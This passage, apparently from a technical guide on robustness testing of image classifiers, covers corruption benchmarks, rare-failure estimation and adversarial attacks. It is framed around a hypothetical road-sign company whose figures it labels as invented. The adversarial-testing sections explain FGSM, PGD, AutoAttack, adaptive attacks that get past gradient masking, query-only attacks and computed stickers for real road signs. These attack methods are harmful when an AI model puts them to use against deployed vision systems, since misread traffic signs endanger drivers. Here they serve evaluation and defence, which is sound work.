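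Using the same photographs with and without fog narrows the interval for the difference in accuracy. With two separate collections of 2,000 photographs each and the same accuracies, the interval would run from 3.1 to 5.9 percentage points.

The company has to repeat the test at the other three visibilities. The extra tests don't make a false pass more likely, because the claim requires a pass at all four. A false pass would become more likely if the company tested four versions of the classifier and reported the best one.

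### Tests that need no labels

In metamorphic testing, the tester states how a model's answer should respond to a change in the input, then checks pairs of answers against that rule. For example, adding fog to a photograph of a road sign should not change the classifier's answer, because the sign still means the same thing. If the classifier outputs "speed limit 50" for the clear photograph and "speed limit 80" after software adds fog, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can count the failure without knowing what the sign shows. A car company can therefore run this test on the thousands of unlabelled photographs its cars collect every day.

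The rule can also require a different answer. For a mirrored "turn left" sign, an unchanged answer counts as a failure.

Metamorphic tests measure only consistency, so they miss signs that the classifier misreads in the same way with and without fog. They also count improvements as failures. On the 2,000 photographs above, the test would report at least 130 failures, including the 20 signs that the classifier reads correctly only in fog. It would report more if the classifier gave two different wrong answers for any of the 40 signs it misread both times. The company should use these tests to search large collections for unstable answers, and use labelled photographs to decide whether the claim holds.

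*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied the same idea to short image sequences. Its ImageNet-P test measures how often a model's answer changes between frames in sequences of more than 30 frames. When the image size changed slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a 15.6% chance of changing its answer at each step. A road sign also grows in the picture as a car approaches, so the company could run this test on its own recordings without adding artificial disturbance.

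For text, the ISO draft refers to CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. The tester applies automatic changes to a broad set of sentences and records a failure rate for each kind of change. Some changes should leave the answer the same, such as swapping two neighbouring characters to imitate a typing error or adding a random web address to the end of a social media post. For a system that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the system's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least does not fall by more than a set amount.

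Even swapping two neighbouring letters can change the meaning of a sentence, as when "united" becomes "untied", so a tester should read a sample of the altered sentences and remove those whose correct answer has changed. Large language models are also sensitive to how a user words an instruction, so they need further tests.

### ImageNet-C

Each developer can choose its own fog, so two companies' results are rarely comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C to give researchers a common test. They took the validation photographs from ImageNet and applied 15 types of disturbance, which they call corruptions:

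- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the collection. Some types are harder than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For corruption *c*, with *E* for the error rate of the model under test and *A* for AlexNet's, the corruption error is

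CE*c* = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) ÷ (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

where the numbers denote the severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A model can score well on mean corruption error (mCE) simply because it makes fewer errors on clean images. The relative mCE therefore measures how much a model's error rate rises from clean to corrupted images, and divides that by the rise for AlexNet, the baseline model. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% on clean images to an average of 80% in fog, and a newer model's rises from 24% to 62%. The newer model's corruption error is 62 ÷ 80, or 78%. But its error rate rose by 38 points, compared with 36 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 38 ÷ 36, or 106%.

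In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement since AlexNet came mostly from better accuracy in general and that robustness itself had barely changed. Accuracy on clean images was also a poor guide to choosing a model. ResNeXt-50, a related design, had an error rate on clean images only one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2. DenseNet-121 had a higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean images but a lower mCE.

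Among newer models, too, the one that performs best may not be the most stable. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tests how well models match corresponding parts of objects in different pictures under adverse conditions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a better average result than DINOv2 under those conditions, at 60.8%, but it kept 88% of its performance on clean images, while DINOv2 kept 92%. A buyer who needs the best result in bad weather and one who needs predictable behaviour could reasonably choose different models.

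A single average also depends on which disturbances it includes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotations, translations or partly hidden objects. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds that a benchmark can give too much weight to some kinds of robustness if models that resist one corruption also tend to resist another. For the road-sign company, fog would make up one fifteenth of the score, and rain would not be included. The company can use fixed severities, but it should report the error rate for each disturbance and leave out the division by AlexNet's error rate, which is of no use to a driver.

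### What the benchmark measures now

ImageNet-C was designed for models that had never seen the disturbances it tests. Many current models learn from huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore now familiar to these models. Scores have levelled off near the maximum, and a high score may reflect exposure during training more than an ability to handle unfamiliar disturbances.

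As a replacement, they designed six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and tested 58 models on them. Accuracy varied far more than on ImageNet-C. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants on most distortions. This overturns Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 view that even the best classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

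Models have also improved greatly on the older test, ImageNet-C, where a lower score is better. *DINOv3* (2025) lists a score of 19.6 for its largest model and 24.1 for its predecessor. These scores can be compared with those from 2019 only if both were divided by AlexNet's errors in the same way. Small models still struggle with newer test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses two of them: ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has twelve based on three-dimensional effects. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small networks averaged roughly 50% accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar and 42% on ImageNet-3DCC at the highest severity. They reached only about 16% with simulated bit errors, which damage the image file.

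The criticism by Li and colleagues matters most to researchers who want to know how models handle unfamiliar disturbances. A company whose cars drive in fog wants a model that reads signs in fog, and it matters little to the driver whether the model learned this from foggy web images or in some other way. The company would still be wrong to infer from a good fog score that the model will cope with a disturbance nobody has tested.

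### Training on the disturbances used in the test

Developers can also create this exposure deliberately. Li and colleagues further trained one large model on about 336,000 images altered with their own six distortions, to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaic images and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Seen alone, the second set of scores would make the model seem far better prepared for unfamiliar images than the first test suggested.

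Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and asked those who did to disclose it. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily cope with another. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four further corruptions, one for each category, so that developers could tune their models without using the test. A training method may still succeed because the changes it makes to images happen to resemble the test corruptions. Li and colleagues cite research by Mintun and colleagues that found this in methods developed for ImageNet-C.

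The road-sign company can reasonably train on fog, which is part of the classifier's domain of use. But if the same software generates the fog for training and testing, the classifier may learn patterns specific to that software. The company should therefore test with a second fog generator and with real photographs. To find out how the classifier handles unfamiliar disturbances, the company can leave one type, such as mud on the lens, out of training.

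### Simulated and real weather

The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If visibility *V* is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, an object at distance *d* keeps approximately 0.05^(*d*/*V*) of its contrast. At a visibility of 100 metres, a sign 10 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast and a sign 60 metres away only 17%. The company therefore needs to know the distance to each sign to simulate a stated visibility correctly. It should also report accuracy by distance, because an overall average can hide poor accuracy on distant signs.

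Suppose the company also photographs 300 different signs in real fog with a visibility of 200 metres, and the classifier reads 90% of them correctly. This is lower than the 92.5% in simulated fog, but the 95% interval for the real-fog result runs from about 87% to 93%, so the two results are compatible. With 300 signs, the company can detect a badly wrong simulation but not an error of two or three percentage points.

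Bad conditions also tend to occur together, and separate results do not predict their combined effect. If fog lowers accuracy by 4.5 points and motion blur by 2, the two together could lower it by 12, because each removes detail that the classifier uses to cope with the other. The software should apply the disturbances in the order they arise: fog in the air, then blur from movement, then noise in the sensor, then compression of the file. The last step is easy to forget. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even its "Gaussian noise" images combine two disturbances.

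The test must use the same version of the classifier that runs in the car. Engineers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit it on a small processor, which can change some of its outputs. The ISO draft recommends statistical tests after such a conversion to check that the network still meets the thresholds.

### Failures too rare to count

Some disturbances cause failures so rarely that an ordinary test finds none. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large (the "rule of three"). After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about 0.1%. If the company's cars meet a million signs in fog each year, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures a year. To show a rate below one in a million, the company would need about three million independent tests without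 a failure.

Random sampling is slow here because nearly all of the samples are easy cases. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which moves towards the failures in stages. For one photograph and one type of random disturbance, it works as follows:

1. Define a score that shows how close the classifier is to an error, namely the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The score is negative while the answer is right and reaches zero at an error.
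2. Draw 10,000 random versions of the disturbance and compute the score for each.
3. Keep the 10% closest to an error, and use the lowest score among them as the new level. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over, and reject any change that takes its score back below the level. The rules for accepting changes keep the samples in line with the original distribution of disturbances.
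5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If the method keeps 10% of the samples in each of five rounds and 40% of the samples in the sixth are errors, the failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. The method reaches this figure without having to estimate a probability below 10% in any round.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had defined 500 properties for the network and used formal methods to establish that 172 of them could fail and 328 could not. Multilevel splitting found a failure for all 172, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with ten billion samples for each property. A typical run of multilevel splitting took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Both gave an estimated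 failure probability of zero for all 328 safe properties. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the estimates from multilevel splitting agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible.

These are good results, but the collision network has only six inputs, which made it small enough for researchers to check the answers. No such check exists for the rarest failures of a large classifier.

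Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn the estimate of a network's failure rate into a pass-or-fail test. The user chooses a critical failure probability and an acceptable risk of passing a network that exceeds it. The method keeps a small set of samples and, at each step, replaces the one furthest from an error with a modified copy of another that is closer. If no error appears within a fixed number of steps, the network passes.

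With *N* samples and a true failure probability *p*, an error appears after *N* × ln(1/*p*) replacements on average. For two samples and a probability of one in ten billion, the average is 46. Tit and colleagues require 64 steps to keep the risk of a wrong pass at 1%. At about 50 runs of the network per step, the test takes about 3,200 runs. Plain sampling would need about 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same conclusion. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, by the same researchers, also uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect its output.

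The saving and the 1% both assume that each replacement is effectively an independent sample, which is hard to check. With two samples, each replacement starts as a copy of the other and may still be close to it after 50 small random changes. If the errors lie in a separate region that these changes never reach, the network passes even though the errors exist. Running the method several times from different starting points takes little computation and may reveal this problem, but agreement between the runs does not rule it out.

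An error that either method finds is real, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence that the network has no failures. Webb and colleagues stop the calculation once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, since it would otherwise never end for a network without failures, and they then report zero. The method therefore cannot distinguish an impossible failure from one rarer than the minimum, which an attacker might still find.

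The result also applies only to the disturbance that the tester modelled. A failure probability of one in a billion under random pixel noise is no evidence of how the model performs in fog. Each calculation usually covers only altered versions of one photograph, so the company would have to repeat it on a representative sample of signs before making any claim about the product.

### Confidence, dropout and curvature

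The ISO draft also describes measures that do not count errors at all. One is Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the classes:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

A model can be confident and wrong, so the draft's claim that lower entropy across a model's predictions suggests greater robustness can mislead. Suppose the classifier sees a 30 sign in fog. If it gives 99% to "speed limit 80" and 1% to "speed limit 30", the entropy is 0.06. If it gives 60% to the correct answer and 40% to the wrong one, the entropy is 0.67. Judged by entropy, the classifier therefore appears more robust when it misreads the sign.

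A developer can also lower the entropy without improving the model. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by ten makes the resulting probabilities more extreme, so the model appears more robust, but its answers, and therefore its accuracy in fog, stay the same.

Monte Carlo dropout has a similar weakness. The tester runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. The draft treats low variation as a sign of robustness. But the reduced networks all come from the same training, so if the training photographs lacked low sun in fog, they may all make the same mistake. The draft lists both measures under statistical reliability engineering, where a system passes if its probability of failure is low enough, but neither measure produces such a probability.

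Confidence scores can serve as alarms while the product is running, if the company tests how well they flag errors. If the classifier is more than 95% confident in 60 of its 150 wrong readings in fog, a display that goes blank at 95% confidence or below will still show those 60. The company should report the number of wrong readings still shown alongside the share of correct readings that the alarm would suppress.

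Curvature analysis, which treats a simpler geometric shape of the outputs as a sign of robustness, is less directly related to actual errors. A network that gives the same output for every input has the simplest possible shape but is useless. Estimates of the smallest change that would alter an answer can also mislead. Webb and colleagues mention one that was meant to be a lower bound but often exceeded the size of a change known to cause an error. Where the company has labelled photographs, counting the errors is simpler and more informative.

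## Testing with inputs designed to cause errors

In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and looks for a change to each test photograph, within the perturbation budget, that makes the classifier err. Tests with fog or noise reveal only the errors that those conditions happen to cause.

### Why random noise cannot replace an attack

A linear model shows how much the search matters. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 input numbers by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change raises the score by 0.01ε, so together they raise it by 100ε.

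If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01ε = ε, a hundredth of the worst case. The chance that random changes push the score even a tenth of the way to the worst case is less than one in 10²³, so random testing has practically no chance of finding the worst case. The gap grows with the number of inputs, because the worst case rises in proportion to that number and the typical random movement only in proportion to its square root.

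In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument to explain why changes too small to notice can mislead a network. Their simple linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale in the worst-case direction raised the error rate to 99%.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for attacked inputs in training. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Two others, trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. A network trained on attacked digits misclassified 17.9%.

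### One step or many

A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read the harmful directions, but anyone who has its parameters can compute the gradient. This is a list that gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

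Here *x* is the photograph, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters, *L* the loss and ∇*L* its gradient with respect to the photograph. The sign function keeps the sign of each gradient value and discards its size. If the gradient values for three pixel values are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05, FGSM with ε = 4 adds 4 to the first pixel value, subtracts 4 from the second and adds 4 to the third.

FGSM is exact for a linear model, and it is fast for any model because it needs only one gradient. However, the gradient describes the loss close to the original photograph and may point the wrong way further out. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet experiment in which FGSM caused error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, so making the budget sixteen times larger had little effect.

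Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test. In a formula,

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the allowed range. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the photograph.
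2. Compute the gradient there and move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value, or outside the scale from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and check whether the classifier now errs.
5. If it does not, start again from another random point.

*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) gives the formula for clipping each number as min(*x* + ε, max(*x* − ε, *a*)), where *x* is the original value, ε is the budget (the most the value may change), and *a* is the value after the step. For example, if the original value is 120 and the budget is 4, a step of 2 from 123 gives 125, which is clipped to 124.

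Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier that they had trained to resist PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss each time. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

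### How large is a change?

A budget limits the size of a change, usually measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the changes regardless of sign. The L0 "norm" counts how many numbers changed.

The table applies them to two changes to one of the road-sign company's photographs. Each photograph consists of 12,288 numbers, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. One change is a faint pattern that shifts every number by 4/255. The other is a sticker that covers 5% of the picture and shifts the numbers there by 0.5.

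| Measure | Faint pattern | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| L1 | 193 | 308 |
| L0 | 12,288 | 615 |

The sticker is 32 times as large as the pattern by L∞ but a twentieth as large by L0. A report that gives only "ε = 0.5" could describe an L2 change that nobody would notice or an L∞ change that can erase the picture. The scale of the pixel values also matters, because Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 where others write 8/255.

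### Counting the survivors

The company has trained a hardened version of its classifier on attacked photographs. It tests this version with ε = 4/255 on 1,000 of the clear photographs from the fog test, each of a different sign. (These and all later figures for the company are invented.) Attack A is a standard package of attacks, and the testers built attack B for this classifier. The hardened classifier reads 940 of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the table shows the results of attacking those 940.

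| | Survive B | Fall to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive A | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Fall to A | 50 | 270 | 320 |
| Total | 590 | 350 | 940 |

Robust accuracy is 540 out of 1,000, or 54.0%. An attacker can try both attacks and use whichever works, so a photograph counts only if the classifier reads it correctly under both. Averaging the two results would give 60.5%, and reporting only the stronger attack would give 59.0%. Dividing by 940 instead of 1,000 would give 57.4%, but this leaves out the 60 photographs that the classifier misreads without any attack. The attack success rate, measured over the photographs that the classifier read correctly before the attacks, is 400 out of 940, or 42.6%.

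The 95% interval for the robust accuracy runs from 50.9% to 57.1%. The company's claim requires a lower limit of at least 50%, so the classifier passes narrowly and would fail if a better attack caused errors on ten more photographs. Adding an attack to a test can lower the measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it, so the measured figure is an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that covers all changes within the budget.

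### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A developer can choose badly without meaning to, and has little reason to look for better settings once the result is good. Croce and Hein removed these choices in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their package, AutoAttack, is the company's attack A. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

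- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss, cross-entropy;
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients but changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

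The second loss, DLR, is included because cross-entropy can fail for reasons as trivial as the scale of the scores. Suppose the correct class leads by 20 points and a developer multiplies all scores by ten, so that it leads by 200. Every answer stays the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy is now around 10⁻⁸⁶. At the usual precision, a computer rounds that to zero, and PGD stops changing the input. The DLR loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all scores by ten does not change it. Square Attack covers cases in which every gradient is useless.

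Croce and Hein found another reason to combine attacks, which is that two attacks can succeed on different images even when they leave a model with similar robust accuracy. A and B do this on the company's photographs.

The fixed settings include nine target classes, which cover every wrong answer on CIFAR-10 because it has ten classes. The company's classifier has 40, so the targeted searches leave out 30 of the 39 wrong answers for each sign. Some testers also shorten the procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, cut the steps from 100 to 40, and obtained scores about 0.5% above the published ones. That error is small for a research comparison, but a shortcut of this kind could decide a result as close as the company's.

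### RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, applies AutoAttack to published models with fixed limits on how much each input can be changed. Its maintainers exclude models on which AutoAttack is unreliable: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each answer. The maintainers say they can make exceptions for models with provable guarantees. They also accept results from outside testers and use the lowest score that anyone has credibly measured for each model.

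*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results, collected in July 2026, with those of the best models not trained to resist attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each test set.

| Test set and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
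| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

In late 2020 the best score in the first row was 65.9%, so researchers gained about nine points in the years that followed. An attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about a quarter of images through changes that few people would notice. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and a stronger one may exist elsewhere. Rankings also differ between copies of the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, puts another model first on CIFAR-10, so anyone who cites a position should give its date.

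### Defences that only hide the gradient

Besides training on attacked photographs, the company has added a step that rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 8. This does not protect against changes of at most 4. A value of 123 normally rounds to 120, but it rounds to 128 if an attacker adds 2. The attacker can shift nearly every rounded value by 8 in one direction but not at all in the other. On average, this helps the attacker as much as shifting every value by 4.

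The rounding disables gradient attacks because a tiny change to a brightness value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the photograph unchanged. This effect, called gradient masking, makes harmful changes harder to find using gradients but does not remove them. Almost all of AutoAttack's 320 successes on the company's photographs therefore came from Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and RobustBench would not accept the classifier.

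The company's testers got past the rounding with an adaptive attack, attack B. They ran the classifier with the rounding to get its answer but computed the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Athalye and colleagues used this method in 2018 against defences that destroyed the gradient. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that engineers already used essentially the same method to train networks with very low-precision numbers. For defences that add random steps, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

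Many published defences failed once someone tested them properly. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that, of the defences Athalye and colleagues attacked with full knowledge, only the one by Mądry and colleagues withstood the attacks. By late 2020, RobustBench listed two defences from leading conferences with robust accuracies of 0.26% and 0.28%, compared with 0.00% for an ordinary model with no defence.

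By 2020 researchers knew that they should test defences with adaptive attacks. That year Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose developers had done so, and broke many of them with better adaptive attacks. Developers want their defences to hold, so they tend to stop attacking them too early. An assessor should ask for an adaptive attack by someone outside the development team, with a written account of which step of the defence the attack targets and how.

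This part of the assessment is hard to standardise. RobustBench's maintainers restrict the models they accept because, they say, adaptive evaluations take a great deal of time and cannot be standardised. That works for a leaderboard, but a regulator or a customer has to assess whatever the company sells, including any rounding step.

### Warning signs

An assessor who cannot repeat the attacks can still look for results that only a weak attack would explain. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 can serve as a comparison because its defence has held up well. They measured its accuracy under attack at 45.8%, and RobustBench later listed it at 44.0% under AutoAttack.

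| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The white-box attacker knows more and can run any black-box attack too | 50.0% under white-box PGD, 64.2% under PGD transferred from a separately trained copy |
| One step does as much damage as many | Later steps should correct the first | 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD |
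| More steps do not help | A working search improves before it levels off | 50.0% with seven steps, 45.8% with 20 |
| Unlimited budgets do not reach full success | The attacker could replace the photograph with one of another sign | No result for an unlimited budget |

The third sign needs some care because even a good attack levels off eventually. The tester should therefore plot accuracy against the number of steps and continue until the curve is flat. A curve that is flat from the first step, with most images still classified correctly, suggests a broken attack.

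The check on large budgets takes the least effort. Mądry and colleagues used it on an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so the result had to come from a weak attack. Robust accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports such a fall for networks trained with PGD, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 23.8% at a budget of 8/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255.

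Software can look for some of these patterns. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 cases known to have it, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be below two thirds. Passing every check does not prove that a model is robust, because new attacks keep appearing, such as the one in *SDM* (2026), whose developers claim it has the highest success rates so far. Any report of robust accuracy should therefore give the date of the test and the names of the attacks used.

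### What the ISO draft would let through

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a short clause on adversarial robustness, which lists FGSM and PGD among the methods that "can be used". The clause does not require an adaptive attack or set a minimum number of steps or restarts.

With a threshold of 50%, the network by Mądry and colleagues would pass if the tester chose FGSM and fail if the tester chose 20 steps of PGD, and the clause allows both tests. The company could use FGSM and report a robust accuracy of 94.0%, the same as its accuracy without an attack, because the rounding makes the gradient zero and FGSM then leaves the photographs unchanged. The correct figure is 54.0%. A high score under this clause can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a strong defence.

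The clause also lists "trace variation analysis" from mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks work internally) as a way to create the changes. This is not an established attack, and the draft does not explain it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists many more attacks, including FGSM, PGD, FAB and Square Attack, but it is a technical report, so it cannot require any of them.

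Until a standard includes the missing requirements, customers can write them into their contracts. They should ask for AutoAttack or something stronger, an adaptive attack carried out by outsiders, the model's accuracy at several perturbation budgets and numbers of attack steps, and the full settings of every attack. These requirements don't depend on the type of product, so a general standard could include them without setting a pass mark.

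### Attacks that only ask questions

An attacker without the parameters can still query the model. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time and watching the score. A naive version makes one query above and one below each value, so a single gradient for a photograph with 12,288 numbers takes 24,576 queries. Square Attack avoids these queries by trying changes to whole patches instead of estimating a gradient.

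The Boundary attack, which ETSI also lists, works even when a model returns only the final label. It starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies and changes it step by step towards the original photograph, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still wrong. The picture looks more and more like the original but stays on the wrong side of the boundary between classes.

For these attacks, robust accuracy depends on the number of queries as well as the budget, so the tester should report it at several query limits, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Limiting queries can protect an online service that identifies its customers, although an attacker may get around the limit by opening many accounts. It gives the company little protection, because the classifier runs inside every car it sells. Someone who buys one car can query the classifier for as long as they like and may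 be able to copy the parameters from the hardware, so the company has good reason to assume that attackers have white-box knowledge.

### Stickers on real signs

An attacker using a pixel attack must alter the image between the camera and the classifier. An attacker who can only reach the sign itself must make a change that still works when the car photographs the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Eykholt and colleagues designed their road-sign stickers to do this.

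To compute such stickers, the tester first marks the areas of the sign that the stickers may cover. The search then works much like PGD, but it alters only the marked areas, using only changes that a printer can reproduce. At every step, it raises the average loss over many simulated views of the sign instead of the loss for one photograph. A pattern that works only from straight ahead has a low average loss, so the search moves away from it.

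Simulation is not enough to judge the result, because printing alters colours and real cameras blur images. The company therefore borrows a test track with 40 signs and drives past each one three times: without stickers, with computed stickers, and with stickers of the same size and colours in random places. Its display shows the class assigned to most of the 15 photographs of a sign. The display is wrong for one sign without stickers, 22 with computed stickers and seven with random ones. Without the random stickers as a control, the company would attribute all 21 additional errors to the attacker's calculation, when six of them also occur if someone just covers part of the sign.

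The success rate also depends on whether the company counts drives or photographs. The computed stickers succeed on 22 of 40 drives (55%), while the classifier misreads 270 of the 600 photographs (45%). The driver sees the display rather than single photographs, so the company should report the rate per drive first.

### Are small pixel budgets realistic?

Critics object that attackers outside the laboratory rarely make faint changes to every pixel. The attackers in the phishing and identity-check cases described earlier used much cruder methods, which supports this objection. A vandal who wants to mislead drivers about a speed limit can also steal the sign.

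RobustBench replies that research on small perturbations has been useful elsewhere, for example in explaining what networks learn and in adapting models to new tasks. That may justify the research, but it does not show a buyer whether a product is safe. A stronger argument for small perturbations is that they leave no doubt about the right answer. If nobody can see the difference between two photographs of a 50 sign, a classifier that reads one as 80 is clearly wrong. Two laboratories can also run the same test and compare results. Such tests also expose false defences such as the rounding step, which a handful of photographs with stickers might not.

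A model that fails at a small budget also fails at any larger budget of the same type, because the larger budget allows the same changes. But it may withstand small changes of one type and still fail on other types. MultiRobustBench tests models on nine types of change, including elastic distortion and recolouring, at 20 strengths each, and ranks the models by their average and worst results. For the ten models it tested, *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between measures of the size of a change. Mądry and colleagues called for better measures of how similar inputs look to people.

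As the critics say, a robust accuracy of 54.0% at 4/255 does not predict that 54% of real attacks will fail. The company should use the pixel test to compare versions and detect weak defences, and estimate risk from test-track results and reports of real incidents.

### What adversarial training costs

The company hardened its classifier by adversarial training, the method behind nearly all the models on RobustBench. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a problem with two nested parts:

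min over θ of the average of [max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

The inner part finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed example. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training photographs with PGD and then trains on the changed photographs. With seven steps of PGD, each update needs eight gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long. The training attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to handle that attack's few predictable patterns but had no resistance to PGD.

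On clean images, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Very small networks trained adversarially gave every image the same label. Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84% by training on FGSM examples. However, recognising digits is an easy task, and accuracy clearly falls on larger collections of photographs.

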